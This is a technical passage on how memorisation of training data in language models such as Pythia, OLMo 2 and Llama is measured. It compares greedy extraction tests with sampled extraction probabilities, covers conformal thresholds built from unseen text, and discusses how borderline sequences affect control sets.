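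The 50/50 test requires more output than the 32/32 test but also provides more context, so neither is stricter in every case. When both tests start from the same token, the 32/32 test checks tokens 33 to 64 and the 50/50 test checks tokens 51 to 100, so they share only 14 tokens. A model whose only error is at token 40 fails the 32/32 test but passes the 50/50 test, because the longer prefix includes token 40. If the only error is at token 80, the model passes the 32/32 test and fails the 50/50 test.

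Moving the window can change the label even when the prefix and suffix lengths stay the same. Suppose a source-code file contains a common licence, and the model ranks the correct token first everywhere except at token 40, a programmer's surname, and token 90, where this copy departs from the licence's usual wording. For simplicity, suppose also that moving the window does not change which tokens the model gets right.

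| Test | Prefix | Suffix | Error in suffix | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/32 | 1–32 | 33–64 | token 40 | non-memorised |
| 32/32, moved 8 tokens | 9–40 | 41–72 | none | memorised |
| 50/32 | 1–50 | 51–82 | none | memorised |
| 50/50 | 1–50 | 51–100 | token 90 | non-memorised |
| 50/50, moved 40 tokens | 41–90 | 91–140 | none | memorised |

There are 49 correct tokens between the two errors. A 32-token suffix fits inside this run in 18 positions, but a 50-token suffix does not fit. A run of R correct tokens contains R − N + 1 suffixes of length N, or none if R is shorter than N. A model that made one error every 45 tokens would get about 98% of tokens right. It would pass the 32-token test from 13 of every 45 starting points, or 29%, but would never pass the 50-token test.

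In Pythia, where the window falls in a document depends on how the documents were packed into sequences. Two sequences can start at slightly different points in copies of the same licence, so one passes the extraction threshold and the other fails. The same text could then appear in both the memorised group and the control set.

Cooper and colleagues used overlapping windows because they did not know how developers had divided the books for training. Starting a window every ten characters gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*, and their main experiments on 200 books and 14 models took 394 days of computing time on a single graphics processor. Checking a Pythia control set would take far less computing time, because each candidate would need only a few extra windows around it. A single pass of the model over a candidate's text also shows whether the correct token ranks first at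 each position, which gives the result for every suffix length.

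## Which sequences does greedy decoding miss that sampling would find?

Greedy decoding misses sequences that the model would reproduce confidently except at one or two positions, where the correct token ranks second. Sampling sometimes picks the second-ranked token and then continues correctly, so it may produce the whole suffix once every few attempts.

### One second-ranked token

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues prompted Pythia 12B with the first 50 tokens of a training sequence and compared its greedy output with the next 50. The first 36 tokens matched. At the 37th, the model ranked the correct token second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the final output was about eight token edits from the training text. But when the model was given the true text up to each of the 13 remaining positions,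 it ranked the correct token first every time.

Hayes and colleagues then used top-40 sampling, which draws each token at random from the 40 most probable, and the model produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time. The true suffix was more probable than the greedy output, but greedy decoding missed it because it compares single tokens rather than whole continuations. It chose a wrong token that was somewhat more probable than the correct one, even though the model assigned much higher probabilities to the tokens that followed the correct one.

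The 16.2% also implies that the model was confident about the other 49 tokens. A second-ranked token cannot have a probability above 0.5, because the token ranked above it is at least as probable. The probabilities of the other 49 tokens must therefore multiply to at least 0.162/0.5 = 0.324, a geometric mean of at least about 0.977 per token.

A token that does not rank first has a probability of at most 0.5, so every position where the correct token does not rank first at least halves the probability of the suffix. A suffix with a probability above 0.5 can have no such position, so it always passes the greedy test. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a suffix with a probability of at least 0.1% can have at most nine such positions, since 0.5⁹ is about 0.2% and 0.5¹⁰ is just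 under 0.1%.

Hayes and colleagues list four more suffixes that Pythia 12B misses under greedy decoding, all from Wikipedia articles:

| Subject of the article | Greedy output | Training text | Chance under top-40 sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece at the 1984 Paralympics | a category for nations at the games | a category for Greece at the Paralympics | 14.9% |
| A Polish village | south-west of Sierakowice | east of Sierakowice | 9.7% |
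| A Japanese handball player | 1984 Olympics | 1988 Olympics | 9.1% |
| A species of sea snail | a section headed "Description" | a section headed "Distribution" | 7.5% |

These articles follow templates that Wikipedia repeats across thousands of pages. A model that had never seen the village's article might still complete the template and guess the direction from eight compass points, producing the correct suffix with a probability not far from 9.7%. Sampling can therefore find a suffix when the model has memorised the template but not the individual article. The greedy failure may then be informative, because the model got wrong the one fact that distinguishes this article from others of its kind.

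### The extraction probability

The extraction probability p_z is the chance that one sampled generation reproduces the whole suffix. It is the product of the probabilities of each correct token, after the decoding rule has changed the model's original values. Top-40 sampling sets the probability of every token outside the 40 most probable to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. If any correct token falls outside the top 40, p_z is zero and no number of attempts will produce the suffix. Greedy decoding applies the same rule but keeps only the most probable token, so it gives every continuation a probability of 0 or 1.

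Researchers can compute p_z without generating any text. They run the model once over the training sequence and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the correct token at each position. Hayes and colleagues checked this method by having Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia examples, and the results matched the calculation. The same pass also shows whether each correct token ranked first, which gives the greedy result. Computing p_z for a Pythia control set would therefore take no more computation than the greedy test.

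Because p_z is a product of token probabilities, it falls quickly with length unless those probabilities are very high. In their study of memorised books, Cooper and colleagues note that 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give only about 0.5%, and 100 such tokens about 0.003%. Their threshold of 0.1% requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token over 50 tokens. The same threshold is easier to reach with a shorter suffix, and would require only 0.81 over the 32 tokens of the Pythia labels.

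### How many attempts a suffix takes

An extraction probability can also be expressed as a number of attempts. One attempt fails to produce the suffix with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. Hayes and colleagues call a sequence (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p:

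1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p

Moving terms gives (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p_z), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of attempts:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

In the Pythia 12B example, p_z is 0.162, so the natural logarithm of 1 − p_z is −0.177. A 50% chance of producing the suffix at least once takes four attempts (0.693/0.177 = 3.9). A 90% chance takes 14, because 2.303/0.177 is slightly more than 13.

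The formula lets us compare a suffix that greedy decoding misses with one it finds. Suppose that a model gives 31 of a suffix's 32 tokens a probability of 0.999 each. At the remaining position, it gives the correct token 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50. On another suffix, it gives all 32 correct tokens a probability of 0.8, so each ranks first at its position.

| | One second-ranked token | All tokens ranked first |
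|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the correct tokens | 31 at 0.999, one at 0.45 | 32 at 0.8 |
| Greedy test | fails | passes |
| Extraction probability | 0.999³¹ × 0.45 ≈ 0.44 | 0.8³² ≈ 0.0008 |
| Attempts for an even chance | 2 | 875 |

The first suffix is about 550 times as likely to be sampled, but it is the one that counts as non-memorised. The greedy test doesn't measure how far ahead the top token is, so mild confidence at every position gives the same result as near certainty. The extraction probability depends on the model's confidence across the whole suffix, and a single position where the correct token ranks a close second reduces it by little more than a factor of two.

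Hayes and colleagues do not recommend particular values of n and p. They suggest choosing them by the sensitivity of the text and the number of queries that an attacker could afford. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the word "extractable" for sequences that show evidence of memorisation and that the model would almost certainly generate within a realistic number of attempts. Both proposals suit questions about leaks. A researcher choosing controls has no attacker to consider and can use p_z directly, since any pair of n and p amounts to a minimum value of p_z:

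p_z ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

### How much greedy decoding misses in Pythia

Hayes and colleagues measured extraction probabilities on 10,000 examples from the Enron e-mails, which are part of the Pile. They used 50-token prefixes and suffixes and compared greedy decoding with top-40 sampling. The maximum in the table is the share of suffixes that sampling would produce with unlimited attempts.

| Model | Greedy rate | Maximum under top-40 sampling | Difference |
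|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% | 7.74 points |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% | 13 points |

Every suffix that passes the greedy test also has a p_z above zero, so subtracting the number that pass from the number with p_z above zero gives the number that fail the greedy test but that sampling could produce. For the 12B model, this is 1,300 of the 9,693 failures (13.4%). For the 2.8B model, it is 774 of 9,870 (7.8%).

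Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more for larger models, which is true when the gap is measured in percentage points but not when it is measured as a ratio. The maximum extraction rate is seven times the greedy rate for the 2.8B model and about five times for the 12B model.

The maximum is also a generous count, because it includes any suffix whose tokens all rank in the top 40, however small the product of their probabilities. For the 2.8B model, only 4.4% of suffixes had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, meaning a p_z of at least one in 217,000. About half of the suffixes in the 9.04% therefore fall below that probability. Still, 4.4% is more than three times the greedy rate, and Hayes and colleagues found that the model reproduced e-mails it had never seen far less often than those in its training data.

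A stricter threshold gives a smaller gap between greedy decoding and sampling. In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a newer model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the suffixes exactly, and 1.42% had at least a 0.1% chance of being generated under top-40 sampling. At least 81 of the 9,939 sequences that failed the greedy test (about 0.8%) therefore reached the 0.1% threshold. The true number may be higher because their search method can miss some sequences.

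The number of non-memorised sequences a model could reproduce by sampling thus depends mostly on the minimum probability that counts as extraction, and partly on the text. Hayes and colleagues found lower extraction rates for Pythia on Wikipedia than on Enron e-mails or code, and warn that the Enron rates may not represent the training data as a whole. Their rates are for 50-token suffixes and do not apply directly to the 32-token Pythia labels, because a shorter suffix has fewer positions at which the correct token could rank second or fall outside the top 40.

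### Repetition

Hayes and colleagues found that greedy decoding misses more of the text that sampling would find when that text occurs often in the training data, even though frequent text is more likely to pass the greedy test. They searched the Pile for repeated phone numbers and prompted Pythia 2.8B with the text before each one. Both the greedy and the sampled extraction rates rose with the number of repetitions, but the sampled rate rose faster and the gap widened.

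The phone number experiment is clearer evidence of missed memorisation than the Wikipedia examples. A model cannot work out the digits of a phone number from a template, apart from an area code, so even a modest probability on the right digits suggests that it stored the number. However, the experiment covers only one kind of text, and a phone number is much shorter than a 32-token suffix. If the pattern holds more widely, a high duplication count suggests that sampling could produce a sequence classed as non-memorised.

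### Two models that change places

The choice of decoding rule can also reverse a comparison between models. Hayes and colleagues compared Pythia 1B with GPT-Neo 1.3B, which was trained on the same text collection. Pythia had the higher greedy rate on the Enron examples, but under top-40 sampling GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts when both were compared at the same value of p. Hayes and colleagues argue that anyone who measured only the greedy rate would wrongly conclude that Pythia was more likely to leak its training data.

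A reversal like this can occur if the two models distribute their uncertainty differently. Suppose one model gives every token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.95. It passes the greedy test, with a p_z of about 0.08. The other model gives 49 of the tokens a probability of 0.999 and the remaining token, which it ranks second, a probability of 0.4. It fails the greedy test because of that one token, but its p_z is about 0.38. If many suffixes followed this pattern, the first model would have the higher greedy rate and the second would reproduce more text under sampling. Hayes and colleagues do not report whether this happened in Pythia and GPT-Neo.

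### The case for greedy decoding

Carlini and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout their study and reported that the decoding strategy did not significantly affect their results. They tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at each step and finally returns the one with the highest overall probability. Keeping 100 continuations at each step, beam search extracted just under two percentage points more than greedy decoding on average, and 5.6 points more at most. The two methods gave the same output 45% of the time.

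"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" left out random sampling because the aim was to find as much memorised text as possible, and earlier research had shown that sampling makes a model's output more novel. This makes sense if the model gets only one attempt. But a comparison with beam search cannot show what repeated sampling would find, because beam search also returns a single output. It recovers a training suffix that greedy decoding misses only when that suffix is the most probable continuation overall.

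In the Pythia 12B example, the true suffix was more probable than the greedy output, so an exact search for the most probable continuation might have found it. Such a search would have missed the true suffix in an example from *The Great Gatsby*. In the near-verbatim study, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 13B gave that suffix a probability of 14.3% and the greedy output 14.8%. Sampling would still produce the suffix about once in seven attempts.

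The two studies also started from very different extraction rates. Carlini and colleagues chose their evaluation set to contain a lot of duplicated text, and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced 40% of it. Adding two percentage points would barely change that rate, but it would more than double Pythia 2.8B's greedy rate on the Enron e-mails.

Carlini and colleagues studied how memorisation changes with model size, duplication and prompt length. Hayes and colleagues found the same trends for model size and duplication under greedy decoding and sampling, so the choice of decoding seems to matter little when studying those trends within one model family. It matters much more when labelling individual sequences, because an average can stay almost the same while many sequences move in opposite directions.

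With few attempts, sampling can find fewer sequences than greedy decoding. If a suffix must have at least an even chance of being generated in a single attempt, its p_z must be at least 0.5. Greedy decoding produces every suffix above that value, so sampling cannot find more under this criterion. For Pythia 2.8B on the Enron e-mails, the sampled rate reached the greedy rate only after about 17 attempts with p = 0.5, or about 169 with p = 0.999. Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy rates may overstate how much training text ordinary users see, even though they understate how much a persistent user could extract.

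The two pairs of values correspond to almost the same extraction probability, about 4%. So for this model, the share of suffixes with a p_z of at least 4% was about equal to the share that passed the greedy test. Similar figures for two other Pythia models show that this equivalent threshold rises with model size:

| Model | Attempts needed to match the greedy rate | Required chance of success | Equivalent p_z |
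|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 150 | 90% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | about 17 | 50% | 4.0% |
| Pythia 12B | about 40 | 90% | 5.6% |

The greedy test and a 4% threshold can select equally many suffixes without selecting the same ones. When the counts are equal, every suffix that passes the greedy test with a p_z below 4% is matched by another that fails it with a p_z of 4% or more. Hayes and colleagues do not report the number of such pairs, which would show how differently the two tests classify the same text.

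Sampling settings can also change a sequence's label. With a single attempt and p = 0.1, Pythia 2.8B had a sampled rate of about 1.5% when it drew from only the two most probable tokens, above its greedy rate of 1.3%, but the rate fell below 1.3% when it drew from a pool of 40 or 80. With more attempts, the larger pools overtook the smaller one. A larger pool lets the model reach suffixes that contain a low-ranked token, but it also lowers the probability of the correct tokens that were already in the pool.

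### Near ties and rounding

Greedy decoding is deterministic in principle, but its output can change with the number format because each format rounds the model's calculations differently. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models and prompts on the same hardware in two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Across six models and three sets of maths and coding problems, between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed.

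The differences began where two tokens were almost tied. On 100 maths problems, one small model gave different outputs for 59. Where these outputs split, the median gap between the raw scores of the top two tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly equal. In comparable outputs that agreed, the median gap was about 5.9. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that higher precision removes most of the problem. Across several configurations of one model, more than 90% of greedy outputs on a set of maths problems diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

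Neither study tested Pythia or memorisation labels, and answers to maths problems are much longer than 32 tokens, so they have more positions where outputs can diverge. But rounding can affect any greedy test. If the correct token and a wrong one are almost tied at one position in a suffix, rounding can decide whether the sequence counts as memorised.

Rounding may partly explain why 10 to 20% of the published memorised sequences failed when Eichin and colleagues tested them again. In one model in *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), BF16 and FP32 disagreed on the top token at 34 of 5,380 positions, or 0.63%. If disagreements were equally common in memorised suffixes and independent at each position, roughly 18% of 32-token suffixes would contain at least one. The real share should be lower, because the top token is usually much further ahead on memorised text, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found. Rounding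 alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a failure rate near 20%, unless many of the listed sequences had passed only narrowly.

Near ties affect the extraction probability much less than they affect greedy decoding. Du and colleagues found that rounding error typically shifts a token's raw score by about 0.026, which changes the token's probability by less than one percentage point. If two tokens are tied, a shift of that size can turn a greedy pass into a failure, but it changes p_z by only one or two percent of its value.

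## Can a threshold be set by comparison with text the model never saw?

The extraction probability of a suffix can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so researchers have to decide how high it must be to indicate memorisation. Earlier work used cut-offs such as 0.1%, with at most an informal check on unseen text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues propose basing the cut-off on comparable text that the model never saw. They apply the same procedure to this text and claim memorisation only for sequences that score higher than nearly all of it. The model cannot have memorised the unseen text, so that text's scores show how high the probability can be from ordinary prediction alone. Cooper and colleagues call the unseen texts controls, but these are non-members, unlike the control sets in interpretability studies, which consist of training text.

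Comparison with unseen text can show that a procedure succeeds for reasons other than memorisation. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat Wikipedia passages word for word. It succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer ones, so success on this task is not evidence of memorisation. A less obvious case is a method by Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), which counts a text as memorised if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using Llama 2 13B and a relaxed success rule, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

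### The conformal p-value

To turn the comparison into a rule, Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, which ranks one score among a set of reference scores. Let N be the number of matched non-members. The conformal p-value of a training sequence s is:

p̂(s) = (1 + number of non-members that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

A small value means that hardly any unseen text scores as high as s. Suppose a researcher has nine non-members with extraction probabilities of 0.002, 0.0006, 0.00009, 0.00004, 0.00001, 0.000003, 0.0000008, 0.0000002 and 0. Four training sequences would then have these p-values:

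| Extraction probability of s | Non-members scoring at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| 0.00001 | 5 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| 0 | 9 | 10/10 = 1 |

If the researcher accepts a false-positive rate of 10%, only the sequence at 0.16 supports a claim of memorisation. The sequence at 0.00001 does not, because it ties with one of the non-members and the tie counts against it.

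The guarantee holds because, if s were itself a non-member chosen in the same way as the other nine, it would be equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it would come top one time in ten. The smallest possible p-value with nine non-members is therefore 1/10, however high s scores. With 5,000, it is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

Researchers first choose the false-positive rate α. With N non-members, they round α(N + 1) down to a whole number K and use the Kth-highest non-member score as the threshold. For α = 0.1% and N = 5,000, K is 5, so a training sequence must score above the fifth-highest non-member score. The 0.1% rate is an average over possible samples of non-members. For 95% of samples of this size, the true rate would lie between about 0.03% and 0.2%.

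The symmetry fails if the two groups differ in ways that affect the score. The non-members need the same source, format and length as the training sequences, and the researcher has to use the same model, decoding rule and way of choosing prompts for both groups. The non-members must also be absent from the training data, even as near-duplicates. Cooper and colleagues accept that researchers can only make a best effort to ensure this.

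### Short and long suffixes in OLMo 2

For their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues used the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage and decoded greedily.

| Suffix length | Training suffixes reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
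|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the p-value of a suffix that the model reproduces. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced those of 91 non-members, so the floor is (1 + 91)/5,001 = 1.84%. Prediction alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one non-member's suffix, and the floor falls to 2/5,001 = 0.04%. With a single token, the model was right for 65% of training passages and 58% of non-members.

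Extraction probabilities allow a finer comparison than the pass-or-fail results of greedy decoding. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold under top-40 sampling was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. A short suffix therefore counts as memorised only if the model is almost certain to produce it. Over 50 tokens, a geometric mean probability of about 0.79 per token is enough, because very few unseen passages stay that predictable for so long.

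About 137 of the 5,000 training passages exceeded the 50-token threshold, but only 37 passed the greedy test. At least 100 passages therefore scored higher than nearly all the unseen text but failed the greedy test. Predictability alone would put about five passages above the threshold.

With a looser threshold, training appears to have affected many more passages. When Cooper and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, about 28% of the training passages exceeded the threshold. The difference of 18 percentage points is more than 20 times the greedy rate, and it is a lower bound on the memorised share if the two groups are well matched. They may not be, because entries from 2024 may describe people and events that the model had never read about, which would make the entries harder to predict even if the model had memorised none of the older passages.

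### Training text among the non-members

Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 passages from 2024, all supposed non-members, contained training text from before the cut-off date. The only 50-token suffix that the model reproduced with greedy decoding came from one of these 12, so the floor of 0.04% is too high.

Ten of the twelve had the top scores among the non-members, which raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, a training passage has to score higher than every non-member. About 23 passages did so before Cooper and colleagues removed the twelve, and about 154 did afterwards.

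They describe contamination as making the test more conservative, because it raises the threshold and so leads to fewer false claims of memorisation. But a higher threshold also leaves more memorised sequences below it, where a researcher choosing non-memorised sequences would select them by mistake. A poor match between the unseen text and the training text can instead make the threshold too low. This happens when the unseen text is harder to predict than the training text would be for a model that hadn't trained on it, and some text that is merely predictable then counts as memorised.

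### Can a model complete text it never trained on?

Contamination is also central to a dispute over whether extraction shows memorisation at all. One view is that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete text verbatim without having been explicitly trained on it. Cooper and colleagues attribute this view to Liu and colleagues and to Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, 2025).

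Liu and colleagues retrained models after deleting sequences from the training data, and the models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned models to complete six chosen texts, using data that shared no n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) with the target text. One method was to train on many fragments of the target, each shorter than n tokens, and the models learned to complete the target verbatim.

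Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as non-members. A model that completes a famous passage, such as a quotation from the US Constitution, has probably memorised it from another copy in the training data. They add that one extraction procedure's failure does not undermine calibrated claims based on another.

The reply explains the 40% figure well, but Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation themselves. They report a high overlap between the text a model completes and its training text, and they mainly criticise defining membership by shared n-grams, so the two sides disagree less on this point than the reply suggests. The reply is less fair to Liu and colleagues' stricter filter, which did remove partial matches. With that filter, the model completed only about 1% of the sequences.

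The point about near-duplicates also does not fully address the fine-tuning experiment. A model can apparently assemble a text from short fragments scattered through a dataset, even when those fragments do not amount to a near-duplicate of the whole. Comparison with unseen text might not help either, because ordinary passages are a poor match for a text that someone has built a dataset around. Such datasets are unlikely to arise by accident, so this problem matters more for deliberate evasion than for the Pythia labels.

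### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 70B to compare whole books. They paired four books from the model's training data with newer books by the same authors and scored heavily overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout each book. They then removed quotations of older text from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". For each pair, they rounded the highest remaining score in the newer book up to a power of ten and used that as the threshold for the older book.

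| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of the older book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

The thresholds are so low because new prose is hard to predict for 50 tokens in a row. A threshold of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.38 per token, and 10⁻²⁷ to about 0.29.

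This comparison has no false-positive rate, because the suffixes overlap and come from one book rather than from a random sample. Each threshold depends on a single passage in the newer book, but the results do not depend much on the threshold's exact value. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* still exceeded it. *Killer Instinct*, which Llama had trained on, provides a check. Only one of its suffixes scored above the threshold, about what one would expect if both books were equally predictable to the model.

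Most of the text above these thresholds could not practically be extracted by sampling. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts, sampling would reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or at least 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed.

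Beam search is a practical alternative to sampling. Cooper and colleagues used a form of it that took about as much computing as 20 samples per suffix and returned 800 continuations, which covered 10.4% of the book verbatim. Even if none of this text overlapped with the 12.3% from sampling, the two methods together would recover less than 23% of the book. So there must be about a third of *The Da Vinci Code* that neither method would recover, even though it is more than 100,000 times as probable as the most predictable new prose in *The Secret of Secrets*.

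A sequence can thus fail every practical extraction test, and so count as non-memorised, while being far more probable than comparable unseen text. That higher probability is strong evidence that the model has memorised it. The books do not show how common such sequences are in a Pythia control set, because Llama 3.1 70B is a much larger model and these books are well known.

### What a score below the threshold means

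A score below the threshold does not show whether a sequence was memorised, because the test does not limit how often memorised text scores that low. Memorised text can do so because the threshold compares a sequence with other texts, rather than with the probability the model would have given the same sequence if it had not been trained on it.

Suppose a suffix consists of 50 random digits, each a separate token. A model that treated all ten digits as equally likely at each position would give the suffix a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰. If training on the sequence raised this to 10⁻²⁵, the suffix would be 10²⁵ times as probable but still below a threshold of 10⁻²¹, so the comparison would not detect this large effect.

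An older method avoids this problem by changing the model instead of the text. Researchers train many reference models without the sequence and check whether the model under study gives the sequence an unusually high score compared with them. This suits random digits, because all the scores are for the same text. But it takes a lot of compute, and for Pythia it would mean repeating the training many times. The number of reference models also limits how strict the test can be. With 256 of them, a threshold taken directly from their scores cannot have a false-positive rate below about 0.4%, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

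Comparison with unseen text can identify some sequences that should not be in a control set, but it cannot show that the rest are free of memorisation. The best false-positive rate depends on the purpose. Someone trying to prove memorisation in court needs a very low rate. Someone assembling a control set may prefer a higher one, because wrongly excluding a predictable sequence usually does little harm when there are millions of others to choose from. However, excluding too many would make the controls less predictable than ordinary text, which would also bias their comparison with memorised sequences.

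### Pythia and the unseen e-mails

Hayes and colleagues made a similar comparison for Pythia without setting a formal false-positive rate. They measured how often Pythia 2.8B could produce 50-token suffixes from the Enron e-mails in its training data and from 10,000 unseen e-mails in TREC 2007, a dataset for testing spam filters. Within 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the Enron suffixes had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the TREC suffixes.

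These figures can be read as a rough conformal test with a threshold of one in 217,000, the extraction probability this standard requires. About 30 of the 10,000 TREC e-mails reached that threshold, which would give a false-positive rate of about 31/10,001, or 0.31%. About 440 Enron suffixes reached it, but only about 130 passed the greedy test, so at least 310 reached the threshold and failed that test. If the two sets of e-mails were well matched, predictability would account for about 30.

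The Enron e-mails may be more predictable than the TREC e-mails, since they come from one company and may contain more repeated signatures, legal notices and quoted replies. In that case, part of the gap in extraction rates would reflect predictability rather than memorisation. The gap also narrows when the standard is looser. With p = 0.1 and a very large number of attempts, the rates were over 5% for Enron and just under 1% for TREC. Hayes and colleagues conclude that matches with the training data are "almost surely due to memorization". This is reasonable for most of the matches but too strong for all of them, since the TREC rate at this setting could be almost a fifth of the Enron rate.

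Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked their short-prompt method on Pythia with 100 random strings of tokens and with sentences from news articles published after training. Their search never found a prompt shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues object that neither kind of text resembles the famous quotations that the method counted as memorised. Random strings are an especially weak check, because a model can hardly predict them.

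Held-out text from the Pile should be a closer match for Pythia because it comes from the same sources as the training data. Lesci and colleagues used this text for a different purpose. Researchers would have to search it for near-duplicates of the training data, such as copied licences. They would also need a separate threshold for each model, set for the 32-token suffixes used in the Pythia labels.

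Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text would probably work better. If the unseen sample mixed code, tables and prose, its highest scores would probably come from number sequences and boilerplate. The resulting threshold might be close to 1, and a partly memorised novel could score far below it. Separate thresholds would make memorised prose easier to detect, but each would need its own large sample of unseen text.

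The size of the Pythia data is a further difficulty. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per sequence, about 146,000 of the 146 million training sequences would exceed the threshold even if training had made none of them more probable than comparable unseen text.

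## What do borderline sequences do to a control set?

A borderline sequence fails the extraction test by a small margin and would pass a slightly different one. Borderline sequences in a control set usually make the difference between memorised and non-memorised text look smaller than it is. Removing them can make the difference look larger than it is, because the remaining controls are also harder to predict.

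### A study that left them out

Stoehr and colleagues had to decide how to treat borderline sequences in their study of GPT-Neo 125M. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 paragraphs and recorded the exact-match length of each continuation.

| Exact-match length | Paragraphs | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 442 | memorised |
| 11 to 49 | 586 | neither |
| 0 to 10 | 12,422 | controls |

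The excluded borderline group is a third larger than the memorised group. If the control set had included every sequence that failed the extraction threshold, 586 of its 13,008 sequences, or about 4.5%, would have been borderline.

They then compared gradients for 50 memorised paragraphs and 50 controls. For each component in each layer, they took the largest absolute gradient of the model's error on the suffix. The controls had larger gradients overall, which they expected because the model finds this text less probable. Memorised paragraphs had relatively more of their gradient in the lower layers, while controls had more in the higher layers. They also searched for parameters that would change the memorised continuations but leave the controls alone, which pointed to one attention head in a low layer that attends mostly to rare tokens.

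The paper is inconsistent about gradients in the lower layers. Its abstract, main text and conclusion describe them as larger for memorised paragraphs, but the caption of the main gradient figure describes them as smaller. Both could be true if memorised paragraphs have smaller gradients in every layer but a greater share of their total gradient in the lower ones. A caption in the appendix fits this reading, but the abstract does not, because it compares the two groups directly. Another caption gives the controls' exact-match range as 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 10, so the error may well be in the captions. As of September 2025, Stoehr and colleagues had posted no revision of the original March 2024 version.

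They also looked at the paragraphs they had left out, in two bands with exact-match lengths of 11 to 29 and 30 to 49. The gradient pattern changed smoothly from the controls through these bands to the memorised paragraphs, with no jump at 50. On this measure, borderline paragraphs fall between the two groups. The smooth change does not prove partial memorisation, because the probability of the text likely also rises with exact-match length.

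### How closely they resemble memorised text

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*. They created borderline prompts for the same GPT-Neo model by taking 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it completed perfectly from 50 tokens and shortening each prompt until the output no longer matched the training text. When they added one more token of the training text to the shortened prompt, the model ranked the next correct token first in 97% of cases. In similar tests on code, e-mails and web pages, the figure was between 78% and 91%.

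A single token was therefore often enough to return the model to the memorised passage, at least for one step. But all these prompts came from passages the model could recite in full when given more context. A typical near miss in a control set has not passed that test and may be less strongly memorised. Some of the next tokens would also have been easy to predict without memorisation.

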